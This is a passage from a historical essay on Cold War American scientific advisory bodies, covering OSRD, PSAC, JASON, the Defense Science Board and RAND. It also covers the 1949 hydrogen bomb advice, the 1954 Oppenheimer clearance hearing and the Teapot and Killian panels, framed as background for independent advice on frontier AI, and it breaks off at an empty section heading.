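# Cold War scientific advisory bodies and independent advice on frontier AI

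## What officials asked of scientists after 1945

From the 1940s onward, American presidents and defense secretaries had to decide whether to build weapons that they could not evaluate themselves. Few of them could judge whether a hydrogen bomb would ignite, or whether a radar could tell a warhead from a decoy. Those with the expertise often worked for the laboratory, company or military service that wanted to build the weapon. So officials turned to outside scientists, at first for single questions and later through standing committees and research organizations under contract. Governments face a similar difficulty with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the companies that develop these models know the most about them and also sell them.

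The British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow described half of this problem in lectures at Harvard in 1960. Time reported his complaint that a "handful of men in secret" make the choices on which survival depends. The New Atlantis quotes a fuller version from his book *Science and Government*, in which Snow adds that these men "cannot have a first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend upon". Snow wanted more scientists in government, which would reduce ignorance at the top but do little about self-interest, since a scientist who has spent ten years on a missile has his own reasons for not wanting it cancelled.

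The other problem was self-interested advice. An appendix from the mid-1970s, *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, describes the White House science office as a check on the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that executive agencies sent to the president. The president needed independent technical judgment, meaning an assessment by qualified people whose pay and careers do not depend on the answer.

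Eugene Skolnikoff had worked on the science adviser's staff, and Harvey Brooks had sat on the president's committee of scientists. In *Science Advice in the White House?* (1975), they called technical advice independent of the Defense Department "crucial" but denied that any council of scientists could be purely objective. Most questions that reach a president involve missing evidence and bitter politics, so the adviser has to use judgment, which is shaped by preferences. They claimed only that outside scientists may be more disinterested than an agency with a program to defend, on matters that do not affect the scientists' own institutions.

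### The wartime precedent

On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on weapons. Roosevelt approved the proposal, and the National Defense Research Committee started with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also headed. Bush reported directly to the president and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, could invoke the White House's prestige when dealing with other agencies.

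The committee decided at its first meeting to contract the research out to companies, universities and nonprofit bodies. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this choice radical for its time, because the federal government then paid for almost no outside research except in agriculture. By the middle of 1946 OSRD had spent more than $536 million on over 2,500 contracts, and its own staff had peaked at 1,500. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that over $330 million went to nonprofit institutions, mainly universities. If the two totals cover the same years, that is about three-fifths of the money.

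Radar was the largest program. Its center, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), employed more than 4,000 people at its height. OSRD also directed the early research on atomic fission, which it had taken on at Roosevelt's explicit request. The Army's Manhattan District took over the contracts on 31 March 1943, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, and the Army went on to build the bomb.

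Scientists remembered having money, access to secrets and a direct line to the president during the war. That arrangement was a flawed model for advice because OSRD judged the weapons it developed. Bush's staff chose projects, paid for them and reported on their progress. In 1950 the White House asked William Golden, a Wall Street investor who had helped organize the postwar Atomic Energy Commission, whether to revive OSRD. Golden said no, as he recalled in Niel Johnson's *William T. Golden Oral History Interview* (1992).

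### What changed after the war

Bush closed OSRD in 1947, despite objections from within the agency. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, he hoped its absence would make the need for a peacetime science agency more obvious. Much of the work went to the military instead. In its report on the closure, Time wrote that university scientists had "acquired a new paymaster" in the Army and Navy, and listed Navy research contracts of $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago. These sums were small compared with OSRD's, but they mattered for independence because many of the physicists best able to judge a weapon now worked at universities with military contracts.

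The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also made secrecy permanent. It put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy and restricted information about atomic weapons, whoever had produced it. To see this information, scientists needed a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified material. The government can refuse or withdraw a clearance, so the officials who receive advice also control who is in a position to give it.

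Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs, stayed open after the war, and the government added a second weapons design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. The armed services competed for missions and money, and each had its own scientific committee. A Research and Development Board in the Pentagon was supposed to coordinate the services. Most of the people Golden interviewed in 1950 thought the board fell short, though Johnson observes that few of them knew how to fix it.

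The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had named mid-1953 as "the most probable date" for a first test, with mid-1950 as a possibility, and the National Security Archive judges those estimates "significantly off-base". In December 1947, a panel of outside scientists under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had expressed "grave doubts" about methods for detecting distant explosions, according to *Invention & Technology*'s *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, but American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris. Bush and several colleagues wrote to the Air Force chief of staff about the detection evidence on 20 September, in a letter filed with the National Security Archive's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949). Three days later, President Truman announced the test in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R.* (1949).

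During the war, officials had mostly asked scientists to make something work. Once the United States had a nuclear-armed rival, officials also wanted to know what that rival could build, how soon, and whether an expensive American response would be worthwhile. Two kinds of weapon dominated the next decades. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptor rockets to destroy incoming warheads. Decisions to spend a great deal of money on either depended on technical points that only a few specialists could check.

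### Advice on weapons and advice on funding

"Science advice" covers both telling a president whether a missile will work and telling the government how much to spend on research, and on whose. Skolnikoff and Brooks call the first an advisory function for the president and the second a science policy function for the executive branch, but admit that in practice the difference is one of emphasis. To help decide which research to fund, agencies ask recognized scientists to rank competing proposals, a procedure known as peer review. The founding text of this funding role is *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which Bush wrote in 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017) traces that report to a letter from Roosevelt, who had asked how the wartime research effort could serve the country in peace.

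The two jobs came into conflict almost at once. In December 1950 Golden recommended that President Harry Truman appoint a science adviser, chiefly for military matters. The governing board of the new National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, voted against the idea in January 1951. Its members feared an adviser would lower the foundation's standing and interfere with its funding. They dropped their opposition a month later.

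A president who hears the same adviser assess a bomber and argue for university funding may start to trust both kinds of advice less. Henry Simmons (1975), in *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo for the Ford White House, describes this happening to Donald Hornig, Lyndon Johnson's science adviser. Hornig tried to protect basic research from Vietnam War budget cuts, and the White House staff came to see him as a lobbyist for scientists. Skolnikoff and Brooks go further, arguing that confusion between the two functions helped to destroy the White House science office. Both had worked in that system, so their view is informed, but they also had a stake in it because they were arguing for a particular replacement. This report mainly covers advice on weapons and, later, on AI models, and discusses funding where it affected what advisers could say.

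### Six parts of an advisory arrangement

Any arrangement for advice has six parts: who asks the question, who is chosen to answer it, who pays them, what they may see, how they work, and where the answer goes, including whether anyone may publish it. These six recur in every case below because a body can be independent in one and dependent in another.

In April 1951, for example, Truman wrote to Oliver Buckley, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, setting out most of what he wanted from his first science advisory committee (Truman Library, 1951). He and his director of defense mobilization, the official in charge of preparing the economy for the Korean War, wanted "independent advice" on how the agencies' defense research fitted together, reports on progress and gaps, and help with plans for mobilizing scientists. Truman also asked the committee to pass on the views of the scientific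 community. This task fits awkwardly with the others, because a spokesman for scientists is not a disinterested judge of what scientists should get.

Truman chose eleven members, including Oppenheimer, with Buckley as chairman. Three others headed or represented federal science bodies whose work the committee would have to review, among them the chairman of the Pentagon's Research and Development Board. This overlap continued in later years. AIP's *United States. Science Advisory Committee* lists Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, as a member from 1955 to 1957.

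The letter contains nothing about pay. Buckley's laboratories were then developing the Army's Nike antiaircraft missile, a connection people would later have questioned. Johnson asked Golden whether anyone in 1950 had worried about a corporate executive serving as science adviser. Golden replied that it was of no significant concern, and should not have been "if you are dealing with honorable people". The committee's members had earned some trust during the war, but Golden's answer depends entirely on their character, which outsiders cannot check.

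Truman sent copies of the letter to the agency heads and requested their "full cooperation", which was weaker than giving the members a right to see information. Skolnikoff and Brooks thought detailed information from the working level was the key to finding problems, and that even a White House office had trouble getting it from an unwilling agency. The members could choose how they worked, since Truman expected them to call on private groups and individuals for help.

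The committee's answers went to the mobilization director as well as to Truman, whose letter does not mention publication. The committee sat in the director's office, outside the president's own staff, and Simmons describes it as low-profile and languishing. In November 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellites, Dwight Eisenhower moved it into the White House and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Most of the scientists stayed the same, but the recipient of their advice changed.

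Congress recently ordered a study of how plutonium ages in the cores, or "pits", of American nuclear weapons, and assigned it to JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists. Even the unclassified executive summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) carries a notice limiting distribution to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the weapons, and its contractors. The conclusions still reached the public. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, reported that the changes in the pits "do not call into question present weapons performance", and that JASON nonetheless encouraged the agency to keep building up its capacity to make new ones.

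### Four bodies compared

Four organizations did much of this work over the long run. The table gives each one's patron, meaning the office or organization that pays for its work and chooses its questions. The older membership figures come from the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*. The source for JASON in 2026 is HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a contract notice. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that JASON insists on selecting its own members. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced the merger of the Defense Science Board (DSB). Jamison (2026), *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order*, reports RAND's latest large order.

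| Body | Founded | Patron | Members | Typical product | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSAC | 1957, out of the 1951 committee | The president | 18 part-time scientists and engineers on four-year terms | Panel report for the president, such as one on a nuclear test ban | Nixon ended it in 1973 |
| JASON | 1960 | The Defense Department, with other agencies paying for single studies | About 40 academics in the early 1970s, about 70 scholars in 2026; they pick their own successors | Technical study of one question, often classified | Active in 2026; its Pentagon contract ran to August and officials sought a follow-on |
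| DSB | 1956 | The secretary of defense | 24 in the early 1970s, mainly from defense-related industries | Report to the secretary on a military technology | The Pentagon merged it into a new board in 2026 |
| RAND | 1946 | The Air Force at first, later many agencies | Full-time salaried researchers | Systems analysis: a comparison of whole weapon systems by cost and effectiveness, under stated assumptions | Active; won a $452.5 million Pentagon task order in July 2026 |

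None of the four bodies was fully independent. The DSB had direct access to the secretary of defense, but most of its members came from industries that sold weapons to his department. JASON chose its own members but needed an agency or Congress to want a study. PSAC was the closest to the president but the least protected from being abolished. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidential boards without a basis in statute tended not to last, and Richard Nixon ended PSAC in 1973 simply by accepting its members' routine resignations and not replacing them. A statute might not have saved it. Two years later, Skolnikoff and Brooks thought that a president would almost certainly ignore a White House body whose power did not depend on him, and would probably destroy it.

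## Access to secrets and the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing

Officials can withdraw an adviser's security clearance and so end that person's advice without having to rebut it. The adviser can no longer read laboratory reports or attend briefings, and often cannot find out what question the government is trying to answer.

Losing a clearance also weakens an adviser's later public statements, since any official can reply that the adviser has not seen the evidence. J. Robert Oppenheimer made this argument in a July 1953 essay, five months before the government cut off his own access. The chronology *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* reprints the essay at length. Two former leaders of the wartime bomb project had publicly doubted the evidence on Soviet atomic weapons, and Oppenheimer wrote that because neither still had access, their advice was "unavailing, their public counsel wrong".

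One agency's clearance decision can determine a scientist's access to many others. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had used Oppenheimer very little since 1952, but other agencies relied on its clearance when they consulted him, and Los Alamos still sent him detailed reports on its weapons. Lee DuBridge, chairman of the science advisory committee that Truman had created in 1951, wrote to the AEC that the committee would need Oppenheimer for a coming study of national security. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Eugene Zuckert (1954), one of the five commissioners, cited DuBridge's letter as a reason to rule on the clearance. He understood that the ruling would affect much more than the AEC's own work.

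### The advice of October 1949

The Atomic Energy Act gave the AEC a nine-member General Advisory Committee to advise on scientific and technical matters (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Oppenheimer chaired it. In October 1949, a month after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

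An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Super would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that igniting the deuterium would almost certainly require tritium, another form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Even so, the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Once ignition worked, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap.

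Six of the members expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. These figures fit a standard rule that the radius of destruction from a blast grows with the cube root of its energy. The area therefore grows with the two-thirds power of the energy, and 1,000 to the power of two-thirds is 100. The committee could not say whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs.

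None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority program. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. The eight differed over how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon, and set out their views in two annexes. The majority, who included Oppenheimer, DuBridge and Buckley, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi signed the minority annex. They also opposed the bomb, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge against it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke it.

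In the same report, they asked for urgent studies of how to make more fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

The committee kept its technical account separate from its recommendations, which it attached to the report as "not a part of it". The majority's case against the bomb rested mainly on the danger to civilians and on world opinion, subjects on which physicists have no special authority. But the commission had asked them what to do, and they could not have answered with physics alone.

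The investment banker Lewis Strauss, then an AEC commissioner, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied against the advice. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a different design at Los Alamos. The Teller–Ulam design uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. This removed most of the doubt about ignition, and Oppenheimer dropped his technical objection. He later testified that the 1949 program had been "a tortured thing", while the new one was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. His critics could fairly ask why better engineering should weaken a moral objection.

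The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb less than three years after Truman's announcement, and the Soviet Union followed ten months later, according to *Strauss Champions U.S. Hydrogen Bomb Development*. The committee's five-year estimate therefore held up, but the majority had underestimated the Soviet program, thinking it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have such a weapon within a decade.

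Oppenheimer was also making enemies in the Air Force, whose prestige and budget depended on large bombs and the long-range bombers that carried them. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, a study whose members argued that many small fission weapons would defend Western Europe better than large thermonuclear ones alone. The next summer he played a minor part in a study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where participants recommended early-warning radar and other defenses against bombers. Air Force officials saw this as a slight to their offensive forces. The historian Daniel Kevles, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2003, recounts that Teller and Lawrence also blamed Oppenheimer when the committee resisted their plan for a second weapons laboratory.

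### From an accusation to a suspended clearance

On 7 November 1953 William Borden, formerly the chief staff member of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI director, J. Edgar Hoover, that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer (November 7, 1953)*). Some of his evidence concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and donations before 1942, and the rest concerned Oppenheimer's advice. Borden accused him of holding back the hydrogen bomb and opposing "every postwar effort" to expand production of bomb material. The second charge was false, since Oppenheimer had signed the 1949 report that asked for studies of such an expansion.

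FBI officials thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, though they still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". The government had known most of its contents when the Army cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 and when the AEC cleared him again in 1947.

In April 1953 Eisenhower tightened the standard for government employment, ordering that a person's employment must be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security", so loyalty alone was no longer enough. The White House feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials of protecting Communists, would learn of the charges against Oppenheimer.

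Strauss was now in charge of the AEC. He had resented Oppenheimer since at least 1949, when, at a congressional hearing, Oppenheimer ridiculed his worries about exporting radioactive isotopes. Strauss told Eisenhower that he could not run the commission if Oppenheimer had any connection with its program. According to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), Strauss took steps toward a new investigation four days after becoming chairman in July 1953 and four months before Borden wrote his letter.

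On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and classified information. Strauss told Oppenheimer later that month and gave him one evening to choose between resigning and facing a hearing, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Oppenheimer refused to resign because doing so would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, made the formal charges in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). Most concerned Communist associations, but Nichols also charged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had continued to do so after Truman's decision, and had sent the committee's two annexes to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project. Nichols wrote that the allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's veracity, conduct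 and even loyalty "until disproved", which put the burden of proof on Oppenheimer.

### The hearing and its faults

A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army, chaired it, and the other members were the businessman Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) judged that Oppenheimer "had a just hearing". He had four lawyers and could hear and cross-examine all of the roughly forty witnesses.

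The AEC restricted the defense's access to secrets as well as Oppenheimer's. Its counsel, Roger Robb, had seen Oppenheimer's FBI file, but the defense had not. The commission refused a late request to clear Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had to leave the room when classified subjects came up. Kevles, drawing on the historian Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, adds that Strauss had the FBI tap the telephones of Oppenheimer and at least one of his attorneys.

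In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had "failed to follow its own rules" and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

The faults probably affected some of the findings. Robb confronted Oppenheimer with records of conversations from 1943, and several charges of lying rested on differences between those records and his memory eleven years later. Smyth (1954), the dissenting commissioner, pointed out that two of these charges, about whether Oppenheimer knew particular Communists, depended on "a garbled transcript".

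Oppenheimer's former colleagues disagreed about him. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better". Rabi saw no reason for a hearing, because Oppenheimer was a consultant and "if you don't want to consult the guy ...". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) introduces Rabi's testimony with that remark. Oppenheimer's consulting contract would have expired on 30 June anyway.

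According to Time's *THE ATOM*, even the members who voted against Oppenheimer wrote that good sense might favor simply not using him, but they believed the regulations required a definite answer. Zuckert thought letting the contract lapse would only postpone the problem, because other agencies would keep asking for Oppenheimer.

### The reasons for the two decisions

On 27 May the board voted 2–1 against restoring the clearance. Gray and Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but gave four reasons for refusing him clearance. The first three, quoted in a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, were "serious disregard" for the security system, susceptibility to influence, and "sufficiently disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen bomb program. The fourth was that he had been less than candid in his testimony. Gray and Morgan also worried that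 he had stepped outside his role as a scientific adviser to influence military questions on which his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgment. Evans dissented and wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the hydrogen bomb.

The commission upheld the result by 4–1 on 29 June, the day before the contract expired. Strauss, Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion, which cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and his continuing associations with Communists. They said that neither the commission nor the Gray board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. This is hard to reconcile with the board's third ground. At best, it depends on a fine distinction between his opinions about the bomb and his conduct after Truman's decision, when the board thought he had shown too little enthusiasm.

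The commission's best evidence against Oppenheimer was the Chevalier affair. In late 1942 or early 1943 George Eltenton, an engineer in touch with the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, asked Oppenheimer's close friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French at Berkeley, to find out whether Oppenheimer would pass on technical information. Oppenheimer refused but waited months to report the approach. He then told an Army intelligence officer, Colonel Boris Pash, that there had been several approaches, and withheld Chevalier's name until General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, ordered him to give it.

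In 1954 Oppenheimer swore that the story he told Pash had been a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The commission replied that he had committed a crime whichever story was true, because he had lied either to a federal officer in 1943 or under oath in 1954. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953. The commissioners had real grounds for concern about someone with access to nearly every American nuclear secret.

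Later research has not vindicated Oppenheimer on this point. Kevles thinks the 1943 account of several approaches was probably closer to the truth than the later version, and that Oppenheimer may have lied to protect his brother Frank. If so, the commission was right to suspect it had not heard the whole story, though his motive would have been family loyalty rather than espionage.

Smyth called the Chevalier affair "inexcusable" but judged it the only substantial item. The affair was eleven years old, Oppenheimer had repeatedly expressed regret, and years of surveillance had produced no sign that he ever gave away a secret. Smyth treated a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone would reveal secrets, and thought character mattered only if it affected that prediction. Zuckert wanted a broader judgment of risk, and wrote that no single item would have decided the case for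 him but the combination did.

Thomas Murray voted with the majority but wrote a separate opinion (Murray, 1954). He went further than his colleagues by finding Oppenheimer disloyal, because he defined loyalty as exact obedience to the security rules. But he was less willing than they were to fault Oppenheimer's advice, and he completely rejected the hydrogen bomb charges. He thought punishing errors of judgment would be "unwise, unjust, and dangerous", and that the security system must not create a "crime of opinion".

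One of the commission's lesser charges concerned the quality of the 1949 advice. Seaborg, the only one of the committee's nine members to miss the October meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer left this out of the report. Smyth noted that the letter was tentative, and that Seaborg raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice in December. Still, the commission had good reason to want to know that the absent member leaned towards making the bomb. Oppenheimer was at fault as chairman for the omission, but it had little to do with keeping secrets.

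The evidence of lying could justify doubts about Oppenheimer, but it does not explain why the case arose in 1953. The commission said that the hearing had brought out new information and put old allegations under oath for the first time. But Borden and Strauss had moved against him before the hearing, and both regarded his position on the hydrogen bomb as a sign of subversion. The critic Diana Trilling, an anti-Stalinist, had a similar suspicion at first. In *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, a 1954 essay, she wrote that the transcript had convinced her that his earlier politics were "wholly irrelevant" to his position on the bomb, and that people of very different politics had shared his objections.

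### Whether the hearing silenced other scientists

The physicist Hans Bethe, then president of the American Physical Society, warned in a 12 June statement, printed in Physics Today, that an adviser who fears punishment if his recommendations become unpopular "may be tempted to give advice that is politically safe rather than technically valid". Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) describes two drafts the society had prepared, one for each possible result.

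Some later writers see such intimidation as the purpose of the hearing. Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice* argues that Robb wanted to stop scientists in general from advising on policy, since Oppenheimer's contract was about to expire anyway. Zuckert's concern about other agencies is a simpler explanation for not waiting for it to expire. Kevles puts more weight on Strauss's personal hostility, but also concludes that Oppenheimer's enemies could use the security system "as a weapon against dissenters".

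If the hearing was meant to drive dissenting scientists out of government, it failed. Many protested, including most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos, but few left. The minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954) record a four-day meeting in Albuquerque and Los Alamos, with weapon briefings, two weeks after the ruling. Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949 and defended Oppenheimer in 1954, chaired the committee. By 1957 he also chaired the Science Advisory Committee (Rigden, 2007, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*). Bethe also continued to advise the government, and in 1954 James Killian, the president of MIT, had no trouble recruiting leading scientists for a secret study of surprise attack.

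These men stayed, but they may have spoken less freely than before. The minutes would contain little evidence of advice that someone softened or withheld. Rabi and Bethe were also unusually secure, because they had great reputations and no history like Oppenheimer's for an opponent to use. A less eminent scientist with a Communist relative or an old political donation had more reason to be careful.

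Scientists could no longer rely on promises of confidentiality. The Gray board had assured each witness that the AEC would not initiate any release about the proceedings. But the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the AEC published the 992-page transcript on 15 June, before it had ruled on the case. The AEC said it did so because Oppenheimer's lawyers had already released some of the documents.

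## Short panels for the president: missiles and reconnaissance, 1953–1960

While the Atomic Energy Commission was building its case against Oppenheimer, other officials were asking his colleagues for urgent advice on missiles and surprise attack. They set up two temporary panels. The first reported to an Air Force official in February 1954, and the second to Eisenhower a year later. Each panel took about six months or less, and officials changed major programs within months of its report.

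### The Teapot Committee

The Air Force had been paying the aircraft company Convair to study an ICBM, later named Atlas, since January 1951. According to Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force history of the program, the missile was to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles. Half of all shots were to land within 1,500 feet of the target, a distance called the "circular error probable". Officers disagreed about how fast to proceed, and in 1953 they compromised on a plan for an operational missile in 1965.

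Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's special assistant for research and development, thought this far too slow. He had run a California company that made aerial cameras. Neufeld quotes a description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant, and a bastard". In the autumn of 1953 Gardner set up the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, code-named Teapot, under the mathematician John von Neumann, who also headed an Air Force panel on nuclear weapons. The eleven members included the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner of MIT, and the engineers Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, who had just founded a company together.

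Gardner asked them to predict how much nuclear warheads of a given explosive yield would weigh in six or seven years. The first American hydrogen device, exploded in November 1952, needed refrigerated liquid fuel and was far too heavy for any missile. Weapon designers expected to replace the liquid with a solid compound. In its report of 10 February 1954, the committee forecast that fusion warheads would soon be much lighter and more powerful. Less than three weeks later, a test in the Pacific proved that the solid fuel worked.

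A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket and less propellant, and a more powerful one can destroy its target from farther away. As with the Super, blast radius grows with the cube root of the yield. One megaton is 50 times 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The cube root of 50 is about 3.7, so a missile that had to land within 1,500 feet of its target with the smaller warhead could do the same damage from about 5,500 feet (0.9 nautical miles) with the larger one.

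The committee recommended relaxing the requirement much further, to two or three nautical miles. By the cube-root rule alone, an error of two miles would require a warhead of more than ten megatons. But the old requirement was stricter than necessary for attacking a city. If a 20-kiloton bomb destroys most ordinary buildings within one nautical mile, the cube-root rule implies that a 1-megaton bomb does so within 3.7. If shots scatter around the aim point in a bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance R is 1 − 2^(−(R/C)²), where C is the circular error probable. This gives the following results.

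| Circular error probable | Chance of destroying the aim point, 20 kilotons | Chance of destroying the aim point, 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet (old requirement) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 nautical miles | 16% | 90% |
| 3 nautical miles | 7% | 65% |

A missile that inaccurate would be almost useless with a fission warhead, but with a fusion warhead it would usually destroy an ordinary city or a similarly soft target. Concrete shelters and buried command posts can survive much closer to an explosion. Setting the new figure therefore required a military judgment about targets as well as a technical one about guidance.

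The warhead forecast also suggests that technical limits, as well as the Air Force's attachment to bombers, caused the earlier delay. The warheads of 1951 were heavy and less powerful, so an ICBM had to be enormous and extremely accurate, and skeptics had good technical reasons for doubt. Guidance then improved faster than the committee had assumed. In flight tests that began in April 1959, the Atlas D missed by considerably less than the one nautical mile its engineers expected.

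On 14 May 1954, three months after the report, General Thomas White, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, gave Atlas the service's highest development priority. A new office in California under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever took over the program. Schriever needed engineers to direct the contractors, so the Air Force hired Ramo and Wooldridge's company. Two members of a committee that had urged a faster program thus gained a large contract under that program. Aircraft manufacturers, who wanted the work themselves, complained for years about the company's privileged position. The Air Force tried to limit the conflict of interest by barring the company from making missile parts without special permission, but this did not address the two men's earlier role in judging a program they later helped to run.

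### Killian's panel on surprise attack

Gardner also helped start the second panel. Early in 1954 he read in a RAND study that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy 85 percent of the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the force that would carry out American nuclear strikes. He complained to Lee DuBridge that the Science Advisory Committee was neglecting such problems, and DuBridge invited him to address its members. On 27 March, Eisenhower told the committee about a new Soviet jet bomber, the Bison, and asked for advice on reducing the risk of surprise. In July he authorized James Killian to recruit a panel to study "the country's technological capabilities to meet some of its current problems".

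Killian's Technological Capabilities Panel had 42 scientists and engineers, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes. Separate project groups studied offensive weapons, defenses and intelligence, and a smaller group studied communications. Four senior officers served as military consultants. The executive staff were David Beckler, from the White House mobilization office, and Vincent Ford, an Air Force lieutenant colonel. In the 20 weeks from 13 September, members took part in 307 briefings, field trips and meetings and visited every major part of the defense and intelligence establishment.

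Killian later told the president that the agencies' cooperation had been "generous and complete". Advisers to a single service were told less. When the astronomer James Baker chaired a meeting of an Air Force panel on intelligence in April 1954, he could not tell the members about a British spy flight over a Soviet missile range because they lacked clearance for it. The same panel learned only in September that the Air Force had held a closed competition for a reconnaissance aircraft, the subject it was supposed to advise on.

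In its report of 14 February 1955, Killian's panel divided the military balance into four successive periods. In the first, already under way, the United States had the stronger nuclear force but was vulnerable to surprise attack. In the second, starting in 1956 or 1957, it would be less vulnerable and have a great offensive advantage. The third period would be a transition to the fourth, in which an attack by either side would destroy both. The panel expected the American advantage to end between 1958 and 1960.

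The timetable raised the question of what to do with a temporary advantage. The National Security Council (1955) minutes record that at a meeting on 4 August, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that the timetable might make American foreign policy seem to rest on "obliteration and warfare". Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, replied that the panel merely expected the Soviets to be more willing to negotiate while they were weaker. Robert Sprague, a consultant to the panel, then said that new intelligence on Soviet delivery systems had convinced the panel members involved that the favorable period might end nearer 1958. They had moved the date in the wrong direction, because the Soviet missile force grew much more slowly than they feared.

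Killian and four colleagues had briefed Eisenhower, his cabinet and the service chiefs on 17 March. Killian and Edwin Land, who led the intelligence group, presented the most secret findings at a smaller session in the president's office. The National Security Council (1955) then sent each recommendation to a named department or committee, with instructions to reply by about 15 May and estimate the cost. This procedure made it hard for agencies to ignore the report, but it also gave them a chance to object. They rejected a special office for rerouting military messages and a proposal to let antiaircraft batteries fire freely above a certain altitude, and the panel accepted their objections to the second.

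At the March briefing, Eisenhower asked whether the United States should support a moratorium on large nuclear tests, since the country was ahead. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, Killian's deputy, advised against it because American designers still needed tests to fit weapons to different military uses. Weighing this need against the benefits of a moratorium was a political judgment, and nobody present appears to have given the president a scientific case for one.

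### From the report to the missiles

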